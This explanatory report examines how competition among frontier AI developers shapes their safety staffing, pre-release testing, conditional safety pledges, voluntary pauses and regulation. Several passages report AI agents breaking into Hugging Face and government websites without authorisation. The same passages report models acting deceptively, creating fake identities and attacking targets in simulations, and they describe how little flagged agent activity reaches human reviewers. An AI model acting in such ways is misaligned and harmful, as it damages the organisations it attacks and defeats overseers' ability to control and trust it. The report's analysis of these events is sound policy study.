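The best counts of safety staff come from former employees and are old. Superalignment's 25 people would have been about 3% of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023, and a smaller share by the time it closed the team, because the company was growing quickly. These figures leave out OpenAI's other safety teams. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told Fortune (2024) that the company had once had about 30 people working on long-term AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He said people who focused on such questions were "being increasingly marginalized" and linked the change to the removal of three safety-minded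 board members after the attempt to fire Altman. His count depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety, and it doesn't cover people OpenAI hired for more practical safety work.

Counting departures also overstates the loss to the field, because some researchers continue their work at another developer. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI and continued similar research there, so his move strengthened Anthropic's safety research while weakening OpenAI's.

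There is clearer evidence that a rival's release can change what a company's staff work on. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to press reports of his memo, he wanted more people to work on improving ChatGPT and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. He delayed projects including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. These are commercial products, so the episode doesn't show that safety research suffered.

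### Research papers

Publications are easier to count than staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178, about 12%, as research on safety and reliability, using a broad definition that includes topics such as bias. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while work on problems that arise once people use the models declined.

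Counting papers probably overstates how much of the leading companies' research is about safety, partly because of competition. A company that finds a way to train stronger models cheaply will often keep it secret, but it loses little by publishing a safety finding and can improve its reputation. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month delay for strategic papers on generative AI, to protect its competitive position. If a company writes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers and then stops publishing half of the capability papers, the safety share of its publications rises from 20% to 33% even though its research is the same.

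Counts of papers are still useful for identifying companies that publish little or nothing. Four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* had published no technical papers on extreme risks, so their share is zero whatever the denominator.

### The weeks before a release

Employees have blamed a rival most directly for shortened testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and safety work. OpenAI had no close competitor at the time.

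The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before the model's launch in May 2024. A later *Wall Street Journal* article reported that the safety staff had nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI announced the model the day before the conference began. People familiar with the work said that the staff had no time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal rules allowed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

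This is the best-documented case of a developer shortening a safety test because of a competitor's schedule. The sources were anonymous, but they described a specific decision and a specific rival, and the dates fit their account. The apparent damage was small, since the chatbot was only somewhat too persuasive, but the same shortcut would matter more with a model that could do serious harm.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test of a few days would presumably have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This may well be true, because a computer can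 run thousands of questions overnight, but automation helps mainly with dangers that someone has already thought of and would not replace two months of people looking for new ones.

System cards, the reports on a model's tests and risks, also began to arrive late.

| Model | Release | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | About three months later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
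| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

A company that publishes a card late may still have run its tests. Google called its March release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a card. Still, customers were using these models before outsiders could check the developers' test results. Competition probably contributed, since writing a card takes time that a company could spend on the launch, but none of the three companies cited competition as its reason.

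The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes findings from outside testers. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI and one other company reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. That is longer than the few days some testers got in 2025, but far shorter than the half year before GPT-4. The 2025 and 2026 figures are not quite comparable, because the survey figure is for the tester with the most time, while the newspaper's sources complained about those with the least.

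Companies may also change a model after they finish testing it. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the institute they had released the same version they had put through final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after those tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. Small changes are unlikely to create a dangerous ability, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement that the changes were small.

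Outside testers are short of time as well. OpenAI offered METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to test the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. METR was already working with OpenAI on a longer-term project to assess the company's risks at regular intervals. A rival's release cannot shorten a regular assessment the way it can shorten a test before launch, but a dangerous model could come out between two assessments. Tests before release can still stop a model, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

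### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do much of the research inside these companies, so developers also have to decide what those systems should work on. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task here means doing most of it from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured, but did none of it entirely on its own.

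To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the degree of automation. Because Claude models were assessing Claude's work, they might overrate its contribution. A consistent bias of this kind would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably real even if 26% is too high.

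The figure doesn't show how much of Claude's labour goes to safety, which matters because AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. It is easy to check whether a change makes training faster, but much harder to check whether a model would behave well when nobody is watching. Suppose a company has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and AI triples the capability researchers' output but raises the safety researchers' output by only half. Safety's share of the company's research output then falls from 10% to about 5%, even though staffing hasn't changed.

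A company can expand its safety work by assigning more AI agents to it, but agents need chips. Anthropic's point that safety research uses little compute is mostly true of research that people do. As AI takes over more of the work, research will depend more on chips and less on paid staff, so a small compute share for safety will become better evidence of a small effort.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides outside evidence on the pace, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises its methods and results. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training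 compute did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

If the estimate that progress has doubled in speed is right, Anthropic now forgoes as much progress during a three-week safety test as it did during a six-week test before. A company that worries about its rivals will therefore find each week of testing harder to justify. Safety researchers can also do only half as much work on each new model before the next one arrives, unless AI speeds up their work by as much.

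Companies may also notice the acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If safety measures start only when a company recognises that it has crossed a threshold, late recognition uses up time the measures were meant to provide.

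Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This may be partly justified, since helping other developers go faster could make the race more dangerous. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers have to take more of METR's conclusions about the risk on trust.

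Anthropic also has to divide its staff's attention. According to IT之家, the company's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. That proportion may be sensible if the automatic checks rank the cases well, but people would never see a serious problem that the checks underrated.

### How far the shares are from one third

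In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio and 24 co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to their spending on capability. A group of scientists from China and Western countries had called on leading developers to spend the same fraction in October 2023. The fraction is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculated figure.

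The table compares it with the other figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | At least 33% | Research budget |
| OpenAI's promise in 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Superalignment's compute, as reported in 2026 | 1% to 2% | OpenAI's compute |
| Superalignment's staff | At most about 3% | OpenAI's employees |
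| Safety and reliability papers, 2020 to 2025 | About 12% | Papers by companies and universities |

None of the figures for actual work comes near a third. The two lowest cover only one team at OpenAI more than two years ago, so they understate even what the whole company was doing then. A careful company might already be close to a third under the broadest definition of safety work, which would include content filters, monitoring and training that makes a model follow instructions, but it would probably be far below that under Dean and Larsen's strict rule.

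Most of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute bill in 2025 went to research and training, and a third of that compute spending alone would have been more than $1.1 billion. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with OpenAI, has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. That money covers health as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience, and it comes from outside OpenAI's own research budget.

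Safety researchers may not be able to spend so much well at once. They would have to recruit from a small pool of experienced people, and some of the money would only raise salaries. AI agents have weakened this objection since 2024, because a company can now turn extra compute into extra research labour. But the agents cannot yet reliably decide which safety research is worth doing, so good judgement is still in short supply.

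A company that raised its safety spending to a third while its rivals did not would also have to spend less on serving customers or building its next model. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage, although companies could still race with the other two thirds. It would also give every company a reason to relabel as much of its research as possible as safety work. A regulator would therefore need to define safety work before choosing the percentage.

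## Safety pledges that depend on rivals

A company that promises to stop building stronger models when they become too dangerous loses little until it has to keep the promise. How much it then loses depends largely on its rivals. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some of them had made a pause depend on what competitors do. A conditional pledge is a commitment that lapses or loosens when rivals do not keep a similar one. Such pledges are unusually direct evidence about competition, because the companies themselves wrote that a rival's behaviour could lower their safety standards.

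### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set more detailed rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it needed safeguards against misuse, and security good enough to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing it. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable. If temporary measures also failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its parameters. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling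 Officer, a member of staff, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults.

Even this version had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because the risk Anthropic added would be small by comparison. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

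A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates the safety measures it plans to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to act on them, or to match its rivals, only in certain situations:

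| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it can |
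| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In 2025 Anthropic had to stop unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it has to stop only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither condition is likely to hold often. The leading companies are at most a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. A single careless competitor also releases it from the promise to match the others. If each close rival had an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the promise would apply 64% of the time with two rivals and 33% with five.

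Anthropic softened this slightly in April. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

The July version also redefines "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the company sees, or expects to see, AI progress double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and keep accelerating. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Its promises about competitors therefore no longer concern only the distant future.

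### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic attributes the looser pledge to a collective action problem. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

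In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials end. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the world's most capable hackers as "currently not possible".

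A company without competitors would have the same trouble with ambiguous tests and hackers, so competition explains only part of the change. But such a company could have waited for better tests without losing customers.

The new policy also introduced requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for such a review itself. These measures help outsiders judge the danger, but none requires the company to stop.

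### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited development and release based on a model's level of risk. The April 2025 version still required safeguards before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability, which could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm. Models with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of danger, also required safeguards during development.

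Among the changes in 2025, OpenAI listed a new clause on competitors. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. Its reason is that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. The clause has several conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.
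- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

The company's safety advisory group makes a recommendation, and its leadership decides.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. The conditions make it stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, but the last condition offers little protection when a competitor has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could do slightly more than that competitor and still do very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, for example, had reported no tests for dangerous abilities by June 2026. If one of them released a model with "High" capability, OpenAI might have grounds to use the clause.

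Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It could accept weaker safeguards because of that risk without anyone formally lowering the requirements, and it isn't clear that OpenAI would have to announce this.

The clause may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the whole framework.

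### Google DeepMind and Meta

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. The reviewer gave no comparison of the old and new wording for either company, so these two cases deserve less weight than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

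The reviewers also found that the frameworks of "all the developers" do not require strict application when competitors are less strict. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives. Meta's board has no stated power over such decisions, and the company has not disclosed its danger thresholds. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either company had broken a promise to pause, even if the promise were unconditional.

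Both companies have meanwhile extended their frameworks to more dangers. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and models it uses only internally, and Meta's covers loss of control. A company can broaden its framework while promising less about what it will do when it finds a problem.

### When a conditional pledge helps

Two invented companies can each have full, partial or minimal safeguards. The table shows one company's points, which count its profits and its own losses from a disaster. The other company's points follow the same pattern.

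| The company's safeguards | Rival has full safeguards | Rival has partial safeguards | Rival has minimal safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Partial | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Minimal | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Each company does best by matching its rival, so this is an assurance game, like the one the pizza shop owners played once they had to pay for the harm. Both companies prefer to have full safeguards together, but one that promised them unconditionally could end up with only 1 point. A company that promises full safeguards only as long as its rival has them too avoids that outcome and can still get 10. A cautious board might therefore sign the conditional pledge but refuse the unconditional one. The conditional pledge helps in this game if each company can see what the other is doing.

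The same pledge can let standards fall step by step. Suppose both companies start with full safeguards, and one wrongly concludes that the other has dropped to partial ones. It drops to partial safeguards too, because it expects 7 points instead of 4. The other company now does have a rival with weaker safeguards, so it follows, and both get 7. Neither will go back to full safeguards alone, since that would mean 4 points. After another mistake of this kind, both have minimal safeguards and get 3. Neither company has broken its pledge, and each decision was sensible given what the company believed.

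A third developer that never signed a pledge could start the same decline by releasing a powerful model with partial safeguards. The two companies would then lower their own safeguards to compete with it, although neither distrusts the other.

OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline. Rigorous confirmation prevents some false alarms, and a public announcement gives the other company a chance to correct a mistake. If every developer had the same clause and applied it correctly, no two of them could keep lowering each other's standards, because each would have to stay above the other. A developer without the clause could still lower the others' standards to just above its own.

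None of the companies has promised to restore its safeguards once a rival improves, though Anthropic will try to match better safeguards in some cases. A conditional pledge would be more useful if it committed a company to strengthen its safeguards when rivals did as readily as it allowed the company to weaken them, or if it set a minimum that applied whatever rivals did.

Checking a rival's safeguards is also hard, especially if the rival releases open-weight models. Mistral told Axios that the businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Some customers may have excellent controls and others none, so it's hard to say whether Mistral's safeguards are "comparable" to OpenAI's.

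### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's argument can be correct even if its leaders care only about safety. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of building AGI first and would then cause a disaster 5% of the time. Its rivals share the other 70% and would cause a disaster 20% of the time. The total risk of disaster is 15.5%. If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20%.

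But dropping out would probably change how the other labs behave. With one less competitor, they might slow down, and if this lowered their risk from 20% to 15%, the world would be slightly safer. In Gan's model, a lab that gives up nearly all capability research does lower the risk of catastrophe, although all the labs in the model are equally careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses alone can also count to some extent on its rival's self-interest if the danger is high enough, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too.

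The argument also depends on how much less careful the rivals are. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, whose grades in the *AI Safety Index* are only slightly lower. Handing the lead to them would probably be much less dangerous than handing it to xAI. Every leading company can also believe that it is the most careful, and if they all continue for that reason, most of them are wrong.

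The old footnote's reasoning, that one more company adds little risk, has a similar weakness. If five companies in turn each add half a percentage point of risk, each can correctly call its own contribution small, but together they add 2.5 points.

The reviewers' main objection is that a framework is worth little if the company moves the threshold when a model gets close to it. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first, stricter policy. Other companies may copy the looser pledge just as easily, especially since it comes from the company with the best safety grade.

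Anthropic's record gives the reviewers some support. In May 2025 it activated its stronger security standard for the first time and narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question came mainly from many users misusing a model, so theft by a few employees hardly affected them. The 2025 policy also had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The 2026 list has none at that level, though a new threshold on sabotage covers part of the same danger. Each of these changes had a plausible reason, and some other changes made the policy stricter. But Anthropic itself decided which reasons were good enough, and a company under competitive pressure is likely to find arguments for looser rules more convincing.

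In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has given up hard commitments but respects it for admitting this openly. He thinks it is better to withdraw a promise officially than to quietly break it later. An honest withdrawal has some value for safety, because governments and rivals can stop relying on a pause that would never have happened. It also shows how little a voluntary promise can bind the company that made it.

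### A pause that did happen

OpenAI, meanwhile, has slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was slowing both development and release because of concerns about security and alignment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI cited the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking.

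OpenAI confirmed in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also begun monitoring all internal uses of models that involve tools. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% in extra computing power, which a company thinking only of the race would rather have used for its next model.

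The pause is good evidence that a company can stop alone despite competition. OpenAI says the pause set it back competitively, yet it was still one of the leading developers afterwards. The pause also fits its framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model is "Critical". However, OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure that affected another company, and pausing after an accident is easier to justify to investors than pausing because of a test result. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if its only warning came from its own safety staff.

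### The calls for joint restraint

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these endorsements depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None of the three companies offered to go first, and none is committed to acting alone. The proposals also left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

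In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It does not commit any company to anything, because its signatories are individuals and its request is to a government. It could still help, because a company's promise to slow down if its rivals do has little value without some way to verify that they have.

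Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for AI capabilities to be developed more slowly, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics raised the familiar objection that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. The call did not oblige any of these leaders to slow down first, and under its July policy, Anthropic still would not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

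Their support may still have some effect, because a believable promise can be enough in an assurance game. But a chief executive who intended to keep racing would also gain by sounding cooperative, so statements alone are weak evidence. A visible sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pause, is more convincing.

In November, Amodei made more specific proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called his plan regulatory capture.

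Until such a law passes, no company has to do this, though any of them could adopt the waiting period voluntarily. The best open-weight developer is only about three months behind, but a company that waited 90 days would probably lose less than its entire lead, because its researchers could keep working with the older models during the wait. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the research, and so would the temptation to skip the wait if rivals were not bound by the same rule.

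Altman and Greg Brockman made a further proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold would be or what evidence developers would need to pass it.

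As part of this proposal, OpenAI has decided to unilaterally publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, so that developers have a common measure of progress. Perplexity is an imperfect guide to danger, since a company can train a model to be much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI therefore wants to use it alongside other tests. Publishing the scores is far easier than pausing, but it would still give rivals some of the information they need to keep a conditional promise.

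## What pushes developers towards more safety work

Customers, courts, rivals, staff and governments also push developers to take more care. Some of these forces make carelessness more expensive, while others only ask companies to show restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a way to tell them apart. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, treat safety as a game in which each company is either careful or careless, and list five conditions that make a company more willing to be careful:

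- High trust: it expects its rivals to be careful.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it is careful and its rivals are not.
- Low advantage: it gains little by being careless while its rivals are careful.
- Shared downside: it does badly if everyone is careless.

A penalty for carelessness reduces the advantage of being careless and increases the shared downside. It works like the charge on the pizza shops. A moderate charge made care worthwhile for an owner who trusted the rival to be careful, and a larger one made it worthwhile even without that trust. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators catch one careless company in ten, they have to fine it $300 million to reach an expected penalty of $30 million.

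Lost customers or court damages can have the same effect as a fine. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, not because they believe it. Leaders who also care about the harm itself need a smaller penalty, or none, to do more safety work.

### Customers, courts and reputation

Customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. For example, a business will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its files. But Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, just as they cannot check the software that flies an aircraft. Waiting to see which models cause accidents would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that happens only once.

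Lawsuits have already changed how companies treat everyday harms. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls about five weeks later. The Future of Life Institute reports that wrongful-death suits against leading AI companies have multiplied since.

Courts can do less about catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If it caused $10 trillion of harm, its entire value would cover only about 14% of the damage.

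Customers and investors can also punish caution. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI held back a model that month. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety problems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

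In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The warning may protect the company from later complaints that it hid the danger, but it is not a safety measure.

These pressures probably affect followers less than leaders. A little-known developer has less reputation to lose, and many of its customers choose its models because they are cheap. Developers of open-weight models often do not know who is using them. If someone changes such a model and the changed model causes harm, a court may struggle to decide who is responsible.

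### Imitation of a safer rival

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by adopting a safety practice that rivals then copy so that they do not look worse to customers, regulators and potential recruits. For this to work, the practice has to earn the company enough goodwill to make up for the lost speed. Safety frameworks are a good test, because Anthropic published one first and others followed.

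| Date | Who published a framework | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A British summit on AI safety was six weeks away |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Britain had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit was days away |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (a draft) | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
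| By December 2025 | Twelve companies in total | EU rules had applied since August, and California's were due in January |

The timing of the earliest safety frameworks is consistent with imitation. OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic, when no law required one, and built it on the same idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities. But both companies may also have drawn on METR, then part of another nonprofit, which was promoting such policies in 2023. OpenAI might therefore have written a framework even if Anthropic had not.

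Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are a better test. They could all read Anthropic's framework from September 2023, yet none published its own for more than 16 months. All four then published one within about a week, when the Seoul deadline arrived. A public promise to governments seems to have influenced them more than a rival's example. But the promise had no legal force, and Z.ai and Mistral missed the deadline without any obvious penalty.

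Law probably explains more of the recent changes. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. DeepSeek and Alibaba published none, although they could have copied Anthropic's framework as easily as Meta could.

Imitation may have mattered most because it gave lawmakers a model. California now requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of document that the leading companies had already written voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Lawmakers would have found it harder to demand a document that no company had produced.

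### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own standards can stop a release even if no law or rival requires it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorised behaviour. Jackson reports that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models. This is worrying because a model that oversteps its instructions may then hide it.

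OpenAI had been tightening its rules since the Hugging Face break-in in July. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said that month that many other jobs had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. It also introduced a "blocking" alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

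The delay hurt OpenAI, but probably not much. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later, depending on the planned day. OpenAI also intended to build later versions on the same base model, so it did not have to write off the whole investment.

This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at a company in a very close race. It is weaker evidence that internal standards work without outside pressure, because OpenAI made the announcement the day before a White House meeting on AI and after months of embarrassing incidents. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. If that report is right, the company took its safety staff more seriously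 only after the harm had started.

It is also unclear how strict the standard is. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined GPT-6 Astra, which was already available to customers. In simulations, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Either OpenAI raised its standard between GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, or its tests had missed some of this behaviour.

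Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should be the one to make it. A company's own standards do not bind its rivals, and he expects Google, SpaceXAI and Meta to be especially tempted to release their models while a leader waits. Askell and colleagues describe this same vulnerability to rivals. OpenAI can accept it for a few weeks, but a company that waited for a year might lose its lead and its influence on other developers.

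### Laws in California, New York and the EU

A law can reduce this exposure by making rivals take the same precautions. California and New York have each passed a law on the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Act also covers them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
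| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Largely the same developers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
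| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

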